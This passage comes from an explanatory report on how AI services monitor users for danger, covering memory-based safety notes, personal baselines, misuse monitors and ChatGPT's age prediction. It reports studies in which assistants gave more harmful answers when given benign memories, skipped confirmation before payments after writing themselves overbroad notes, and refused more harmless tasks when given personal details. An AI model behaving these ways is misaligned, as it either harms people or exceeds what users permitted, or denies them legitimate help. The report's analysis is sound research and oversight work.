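OpenAI does not give the starting rates. If the percentages are relative, an improvement of 52% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 91%. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the earlier version must have failed at least 34% of the harm-to-others cases across conversations, and at least 28% of the suicide and self-harm cases. If they are percentage points, those minimums are higher. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use context more carefully, and the figures seem to cover all the changes, so the notes' contribution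 is unknown.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. If the scale starts at 1, an accuracy of 4.34 could mean that most notes contain small errors, or that five in six are perfect and the sixth is completely wrong. These possibilities have very different consequences for users, because a false note can affect several later conversations.

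In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes. This is reassuring for most people but a weak test for false positives. The users most likely to get a misleading note, such as crime novelists and Singlish speakers who complain that they want to "jump down MRT track", are too few to affect an average preference. OpenAI gives no false positive rates for any group of users. It also doesn't say how long it keeps the notes, so it's unclear whether they could reveal an escalation that takes a year.

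### When memory makes an assistant less careful

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer on how AI systems handle suicide risk, warns that memory can help an assistant follow a user's progress but can also sustain delusions across conversations. Ordinary memories can cause problems too. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless personal details make assistants more willing to answer harmful requests.

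The PS-Bench benchmark uses ten personas' conversation histories about subjects such as work, hobbies and plans. Five memory systems stored these histories and supplied three memories with each request. The requests came from existing safety tests and fell into eight categories, including self-harm, abuse and financial crime. Each model answered the same requests with and without memories, and a classifier judged whether the answers were harmful. The ranges in the table cover the five memory systems.

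| Model | Harmful answers, no memory | Harmful answers, with memory | Self-harm requests, no memory | Self-harm requests, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% | 5% | 11–17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% | 16% | 17–22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% | 4% | 10–20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% | 2% | 6–12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% | 1% | 20–40% |

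Memory increased the overall rate in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. The increases ranged from 15.8% to 243.7% in relative terms, or about 4 to 22 percentage points.

Guo and colleagues call this failure intent legitimation, in which harmless facts about a user lead the model to treat a harmful request as if it had an innocent purpose. They found that memories moved Qwen3-8B's internal representations of harmful requests closer to those of harmless ones, which fits this explanation. On a harder set of requests, the rate rose most for a persona who had lost close relatives and friends and relied heavily on the assistant for emotional support, and only slightly for one who mostly discussed daily routines.

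A personal baseline can also make a harmful request seem less suspicious, when the user's past was harmful too. The poisoner in the running example had always scored 50, so another week at 50 looked normal. The assistants in this test were instead too trusting of users whose past was harmless. A personal baseline could have caught those users, because a plainly harmful request is a large deviation for someone who normally scores 8.

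As a remedy, Guo and colleagues had the assistant look for memories that might make a request seem justified, and then add a reminder not to use personal information to excuse anything dangerous. The reminder resembles the fixed rules that Javitz and Valdes applied to every user regardless of history. With GPT-4o-mini and three of the memory systems, the remedy reduced harmful answers from 28–30% to 19–24%, compared with a rate of 23% without memory. The assistant remained about as good at answering questions about the user's past with two of the systems, but its score fell by 19% with the third.

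The percentages in the table cover only harmful requests, so they don't measure how often memory helps an assistant answer a harmless one. If an assistant remembers that someone is a toxicologist and assumes their questions are innocent, it will usually be right.

Newer models can also apply a harmless habit too widely. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026; not the Liang of the 2023 essay-detector study), simulated users told an assistant during minor coding chores that it needn't keep asking for confirmation. The assistant wrote itself a note, then worked on unrelated high-stakes tasks, such as changing a payment, where it should have checked first. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the check less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66–81% of trials and Opus in 35–58%, depending on the type of task.

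These are failures in how an assistant behaves, not in how it judges whether a user is dangerous, but they raise a concern about safety summaries. A language model rated 93% of 599 notes as granting broader permission than the user had given. The assistant usually skipped fewer checks when it had the original transcript instead of the notes. A safety summary could leave out qualifications in the same way, for instance by recording that a user described a murder but not that it was in a novel.

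Notes about a user's feelings also affected unrelated work. After users had asked for kindness following a painful event, Sonnet 4.6 missed 29% of incorrect maths solutions, up from 22%. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the median failure rate across 18 models was 53% on tests of whether models used stored details where they didn't belong, and 97% on tests of whether memories reinforced a user's biases.

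### Profiles of the user

Some systems use a profile of the user, such as their age, health or family situation, as well as the conversation. A safety test without a profile has to assume a typical user, much as a population norm does. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the safety of health and financial advice from three AI assistants, with and without seeing a profile of the person asking. For highly vulnerable users, seeing the profile lowered the model's average rating of the same advice from 5 to 3 on a seven-point scale. For users with few vulnerabilities, the rating stayed the same or rose. The researchers did not formally check the ratings against human judgements, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

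A safeguard can use such a profile before the assistant answers. *PSG-Agent* (2025) builds a profile from the user's chat history, calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 and decides whether to allow or refuse the request. *SaplingGuard* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for adolescents. One component records fairly stable facts, such as age, school and family environment, and updates the user's mood and current topic at every turn. A second uses this profile and the conversation to judge which of 36 listed risks apply, and a third rewrites risky requests before passing them to the assistant.

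Tan and colleagues tested the system on 276 simulated dialogues of three turns each, which covered risks such as academic pressure, family conflict and unhealthy body image. Across nine models, the system reduced the rate of harmful responses from 17.1% to 5.3%.

Most of this improvement remains without the profile. With Llama-3.1-70B, the full system reduced harmful responses from 18.4% to 5.3%, and a version without the profile reduced them to 6.6%. Removing the component that judges which risks apply raised the rate more, to 9.4%. The profile made little difference in the first two turns, but in the third the rate was 3.9% with it and 7.6% without. Later turns can be difficult for assistants in general. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. When the teenager pushed back on an answer, failures on topics such as medication and substance misuse rose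 by 10–12 percentage points for most chatbots that had no instruction about the user's age.

Tan and colleagues ran the same dialogues with ten different profiles, and the harmful response rate varied by only about half a point across profiles. The test therefore suggests that having a profile helps somewhat, but not that the system treats different teenagers appropriately. Every dialogue also contained a risk, so the results can't show how often the system would needlessly rewrite a teenager's harmless question.

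Personal information can make an assistant too cautious. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave models 176 tasks in harmless and harmful versions. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 28% of the harmless tasks when it had no information about the user, 38% when given a short biography that included an office job and ordinary hobbies, and 46% when the biography also included a mental health condition. Refusals of harmful tasks also rose for most models, though the additional effect of mentioning the condition was usually modest and often not statistically significant.

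The biography was about as innocuous as the memories in PS-Bench, yet it tended to make models more cautious instead of less. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks were different, but a service can't assume that personal details will always affect an assistant's caution in the same way. If the service stores a remark about mental health, the assistant may refuse more of the user's requests in every later conversation.

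### The same monitor with and without history

To measure what personal information adds, researchers need to train or run the same classifier with and without it. In *MedGuardBench*, Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to judge whether a prescription was safe, some from the prescription alone and others with a 20-item patient profile that included allergies, kidney function and current medicines. On drugs that were not in the training data, the models with profiles were 12 to 20 percentage points more accurate. Models without profiles could catch as many dangerous prescriptions only by rejecting many more safe ones.

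Before training, adding or removing the profile hardly changed the models' verdicts. Giving an assistant more history may therefore achieve little unless it has learned to use that history. Training the models to write out a check of each risk before reaching a verdict usually reduced false alarms further, in one case from 16% to 10%. Putting a ready-made check in the prompt did not have this effect.

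Prescriptions are a favourable case because a drug's safety depends directly on facts in the profile, and the benchmark's profiles were accurate. A concern score is meant to reveal a user's intentions, which the user may hide or misrepresent. False alarms remained a problem when Khosravi and colleagues tested their models on real patients' records, partly because the models tended to treat a more detailed profile as a sign of risk. A monitor of chat users could make the same mistake with people who have long histories.

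*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors on simulated conversations between users and AI agents. For one type of misuse, a monitor that read the whole conversation caught 96% of harmful cases and one that read only the agent's current message caught 78%, when each could flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. But the first monitor often flagged a conversation before the agent had done anything harmful. Neither monitor had the user's earlier conversations or a personal baseline. With a false positive rate of 10%, nearly all of their flags on a public service would be false.

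## Reports from AI services in use

Tests on volunteers or simulated users don't show how well detectors work on a public service. Companies that run these services can see how well they work, but publish few figures that would let outsiders judge the results. Since January 2026, OpenAI has described parts of its monitoring of ChatGPT, and journalists, academics and a child-safety institute have tested or questioned some of them. OpenAI doesn't say whether it calculates anything like a deviation score, so outsiders have to look at the evidence each practice uses to infer whether it resembles a personal baseline or a population norm.

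### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's automated tools include blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known material. Like the fixed rules that Javitz and Valdes applied to everyone, both use neither a personal baseline nor a population norm. OpenAI also uses classifiers and reasoning models. Staff who review flagged material can dismiss the flag, ban the account or refer the case for closer investigation, which assesses the risk against structured criteria.

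Reviewers who look at a user's behaviour over time probably treat it as context, though they could also use it as a personal baseline. If someone has threatened a colleague for months, another threat would be consistent with that baseline but still concerning.

OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a method or a time. On 30 October 2026, it announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not say which countries received them, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI claimed over a billion weekly users in September, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, so it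 made roughly one referral per 5 million weekly users. This low rate suggests a high threshold, but doesn't show that OpenAI referred the right people.

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news reports about two cases. In one, a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer was accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer says he is not guilty, and objects that investigators received only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter because what looks like a plan may be part of a story or an answer to a question. Nobody can yet count this case as a true or a false positive.

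A personal baseline that keeps updating would have trouble detecting unusual behaviour in any discussion that lasts two months. If a user stays at a new level for eight weeks, a baseline with the weight of 0.1 used earlier moves 57% of the way to that level, so the user looks steadily less unusual.

### Warning signs in recent chats

OpenAI announced several other changes on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will answer more cautiously if a user's recent chats contain signs of possible violence. It will also be able to end a chat in which someone fixates on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several of that user's chats are ended this way. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will also give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for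 asking.

The table compares these measures with others described below.

| Practice | What it depends on | Closest standard |
|---|---|---|
| Less detail about past mass attacks | The subject of the request | A fixed rule for everyone |
| More cautious answers after warning signs | The user's recent chats | History as context |
| Pausing an account after several ended chats | A running count for the account | Probably one limit for everyone |
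| Treating an account as under 18 | How much its activity looks like a minor's | Population norm |
| Less practical information about weapons for teenagers | Stated or predicted age | A rule for one group |
| Banning a network of accounts | Links between accounts, and evidence from elsewhere | Neither baseline |

None of these practices clearly depends on a change from the user's own past behaviour. The more cautious answers and the safety summaries do use a person's history, but as context.

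OpenAI has not said how many ended chats lead to a pause, or over what period. If it simply counted them, heavy users would be more likely to be paused by mistake. Suppose ChatGPT wrongly ends 2% of a crime novelist's chats about a plot, and two endings in a month lead to a pause. A novelist who has 10 such chats a month would have a 1.6% chance of a pause, and one who has 100 would have a 60% chance. Dividing the endings by the number of chats would remove most of this difference, but a dangerous user could then avoid a pause by starting many harmless chats.

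The last row of the table refers to a case in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). An investigation into AI-generated social media posts led OpenAI to find and ban a cluster of accounts originating in Russia that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Many people use ChatGPT to write posts, so each account might have looked normal compared with its own past or with other users. A peer group based on behaviour could have made the accounts even harder to detect by comparing them with each other.

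### Banned users who return

When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban their other accounts and try to detect and stop new ones. A banned user who opens a new account starts with no history from which to build a personal baseline.

In the running example, the service can judge the new account's first week only against the population norm, with a threshold of 46. If the poisoner who averaged 50 comes back and carries on as before, the service flags that week 79% of the time, but about 1% of the time if the poisoner has become more careful and now averages 35.

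Linking the new account to the old one restores the missing history. But the service then has to use that history as context rather than as a personal baseline, as with the question about the colleague's gym.

OpenAI doesn't explain how it recognises a returning user. A method that relied on shared devices or internet connections could mistake a banned user's relative, opening an account for the first time, for the banned user. People can appeal against OpenAI's decisions, but its description of the process doesn't say how many people appeal or how many succeed.

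### Age prediction

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account is likely to belong to someone under 18. The model uses the account's age, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user talks about. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI has automatically placed accounts that appear to belong to minors in ChatGPT for Teens since August 2026. This version restricts subjects such as graphic violence and romantic role play.

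ChatGPT's age prediction model uses a user's patterns of use over time, but it has to compare them with those typical of teenagers and adults, rather than with the user's own past behaviour. Three in the morning is a normal hour for a nurse who has always used ChatGPT then, yet the model could still treat it as a sign of youth. OpenAI doesn't say which signals suggest a teenager and which suggest an adult.

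A personal baseline would be useless for this task because, like the steady poisoner, a 15-year-old who has always behaved like a 15-year-old shows no deviation from it.

A change in a user's habits can still cause mistakes. OpenAI keeps updating its age predictions, so an account can move into the teen version after a long time in the adult one, even if the user gave an adult date of birth. A teacher who starts using ChatGPT to prepare lessons for 14-year-olds might be moved by mistake.

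### How often the prediction is wrong

OpenAI gave no error rates for age prediction in January or October. The best-known figure, that the system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The *Journal* also reported that about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. At that error rate, about 12 million minors a week would get the adult version.

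The number of adults classed as minors also matters, and it rises as the number of missed minors falls. Suppose ChatGPT also has 900 million adult users, the model's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, and the average minor scores three standard deviations above the average adult. A threshold that misses 12% of minors then misclassifies 3.4% of adults, or about 31 million people. Lowering the threshold until it misses only 5% of minors protects another 7 million minors but misclassifies another 48 million adults. Adults then make up almost half of the people classed as minors, up from about a quarter.

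The separation of three standard deviations is invented, but OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it is unsure of someone's age. As a result, it misses fewer minors but gives more adults the safer version.

Adults have complained about being mistaken for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying subscribers stuck in the teen version, and suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions about subjects that interest teenagers may cause the error. YouTube introduced age prediction earlier and also misclassified many adults, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026). These complaints are good evidence that such mistakes happen, but they don't show how often.

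More recent tests have looked for the opposite mistake. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes an experiment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media. Over a week, testers used accounts registered to adults to send about 1,000 prompts that mentioned the start of puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version, even when the testers repeatedly wrote that they were 13, although one of its replies began with "At 13".

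Fowler doesn't say how many accounts the testers used, so the experiment gives no error rate to compare with the reported 12%. A week may be too short for a model that considers patterns over time, and the adult testers may have used the accounts at hours typical of adults. Neither explains why ChatGPT failed to act on a plain statement of age. The assistant seems able to recognise a child in conversation without that information reaching the system that classifies the account.

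An earlier audit found a similar gap in five chatbots (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity). *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) used prompts written to sound like children aged 5 to 11, then asked each chatbot to guess the user's age. The chatbots were 93–99% accurate when the prompts stated an age, birthday or school year. When the prompts contained only hints, such as a favourite television programme, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as the chat went on. None of the chatbots blocked the supposed children, although the companies' policies generally bar users under 13, except that Google allows them on accounts that a parent supervises. The audit ran from December 2025 to January 2026, so much of it was before OpenAI announced the wider rollout of age prediction on 20 January.

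The rise from 19% to 42% is a small example of a cold start, because the chatbots first had to guess with little information about the user. The researchers also misspelled many of the children's prompts to match the writing level of each age. Some adults who have dyslexia or are learning English make similar mistakes, and a classifier that treated misspelling as a sign of childhood would misjudge them.

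### Logged-out visitors and family accounts

When someone uses ChatGPT without logging in, the model has no account age or long-term pattern of use to examine. OpenAI's policy is to choose the safer version when information is incomplete, so logged-out visitors should get the under-18 version by default. If a tenth of them are minors, as in the figures above, this restricts nine adults for every minor it protects. The adults can avoid the restriction by logging in, but this lets OpenAI build up a history of their use.

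It is less clear how well this works in practice. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky say OpenAI has not explained how it would detect teenagers who are logged out. They also ask how easily a pupil could log out to get a quick answer to homework.

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act lets services choose between estimating users' ages and applying children's protections to everyone. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) notes that neither this law nor the other child-protection rules it reviews specifies an acceptable error rate.

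Shared family accounts create a different problem because OpenAI assigns one age category to the whole account. Suppose a parent uses the account in the evening and their teenage son uses it after school. The account's topics and hours then combine two people's use, like the pooled average in the earlier example of the parent and the pharmacy student. If the model classifies the user as an adult, the son gets the adult version; otherwise, the parent gets the teen version.

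The parent can correct the second mistake by proving their age. But OpenAI stops using age prediction on an account once the user has verified their age, so nothing the son writes afterwards would cause it to move the account back. Separate accounts linked by parental controls avoid the problem, as long as the son uses his own.

### Proof of age and proof of profession

Adults whom OpenAI mistakes for minors can prove their age through Persona, a company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate.

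Some users would rather leave a service than go through a face check. TechRadar quotes one who would cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, quotes another who stopped using a platform after it restricted their account and asked to verify their face. Counting successful appeals would therefore underestimate how many adults a service misclassifies, because it leaves out those who quit. It would also miss almost all the minors classed as adults, since they have little reason to complain.

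Users with access to the age check can also complete it before any mistake happens. A service could similarly let toxicologists, biologists and security researchers, whose ordinary work can look dangerous, verify their jobs in advance. It could then compare them with the right peer group and stop flagging them so often.

However, proof of a job doesn't show what someone intends to do, whereas proof of age is what OpenAI needs. As the earlier calculation showed, judging toxicologists by their own threshold makes a poisoner among them much harder to catch. A verified account would also be worth stealing or borrowing. Personal baselines are well suited to detecting that, so a service that relaxed its population threshold for verified professionals could still watch for sudden changes in how they used their accounts.

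Under the October changes, teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if nothing suggests violent intent. If the age-prediction model misclassifies a professional such as a locksmith as a teenager, they could lose answers they need for work until they prove their age.

### Alerts to parents

The Youth AI Safety Institute also tested whether ChatGPT warns parents when a teenager is in danger. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. None of these conversations triggered an alert, though some lasted an hour. The wider testing produced four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is.

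If so, the system does almost the opposite of a personal baseline, which would react most strongly when a user first mentioned suicide and less as the user kept mentioning it. But both methods work poorly for new users. A teenager who opens an account during a crisis has no earlier conversations for either method to use, so only a rule based on the message itself could detect the danger on the first day.

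The evidence for this explanation is limited. OpenAI later disclosed that its systems can take several hours to activate on newly linked accounts, though Fowler also saw failures well after that. If each new account had a 20% chance of triggering an alert, which would still be poor when a user openly discusses suicide, 13 accounts in a row would trigger none about 5% of the time.

### Figures that would allow a comparison

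To find out whether personal baselines or population norms work better, a service would have to apply both to the same users and learn which of them were actually dangerous. OpenAI's disclosures include neither step. They mostly count the company's actions and the requests it received. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports to a US clearing house and 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 309 requests for the previous six months, with data disclosed in 209 cases. The increase in requests may reflect more users or more interest from the police. These requests are separate from the referrals that OpenAI makes itself.

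Totals like these can be the same for services that perform very differently. Two services might each refer 200 people to the police, of whom 100 are really dangerous. If one service has 125 dangerous users and the other has 10,000, the first has found 80% of its dangerous users and the second only 1%.

Measuring missed cases is especially hard. In the base-rate example at the start, the detector missed 10 dangerous users among the 989,911 people it didn't flag, or about 1 in 99,000. Staff who read the conversations of 100,000 randomly chosen unflagged users would expect to find about one of them, and might not recognise that person as dangerous. A company is more likely to learn about a miss after an attack, which is too late and gives a very incomplete count.

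It is also hard to confirm that a flag was right. If police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or the person may never have intended one. A ban leaves the same uncertainty, and the company can no longer see what the user does.

An overall error rate could still hide the differences between the two baselines. In the earlier dialect example, the service flagged 20% of users of one dialect in their first week, compared with 2% of other users. If 1 user in 100 writes in that dialect, the overall rate is 2.2%, close to the 2% expected without bias. After four weeks of history, the personal baseline had nearly closed the gap. A company would have to report its errors by dialect and length of account history to show these differences, and by disability to show whether similar problems exist there.

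OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data". But Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing error rates for age prediction or the number of bans and automatically ended chats.

The age figures would be the easiest to produce, because OpenAI already has a way to check who is an adult. It could invite a random sample of users to verify their age, then count how many adults were classed as minors and how many minors as adults, for both new and old accounts. Some people would refuse, and minors using adult accounts would probably refuse most often, so the reported miss rate would be too low unless OpenAI allowed for this.
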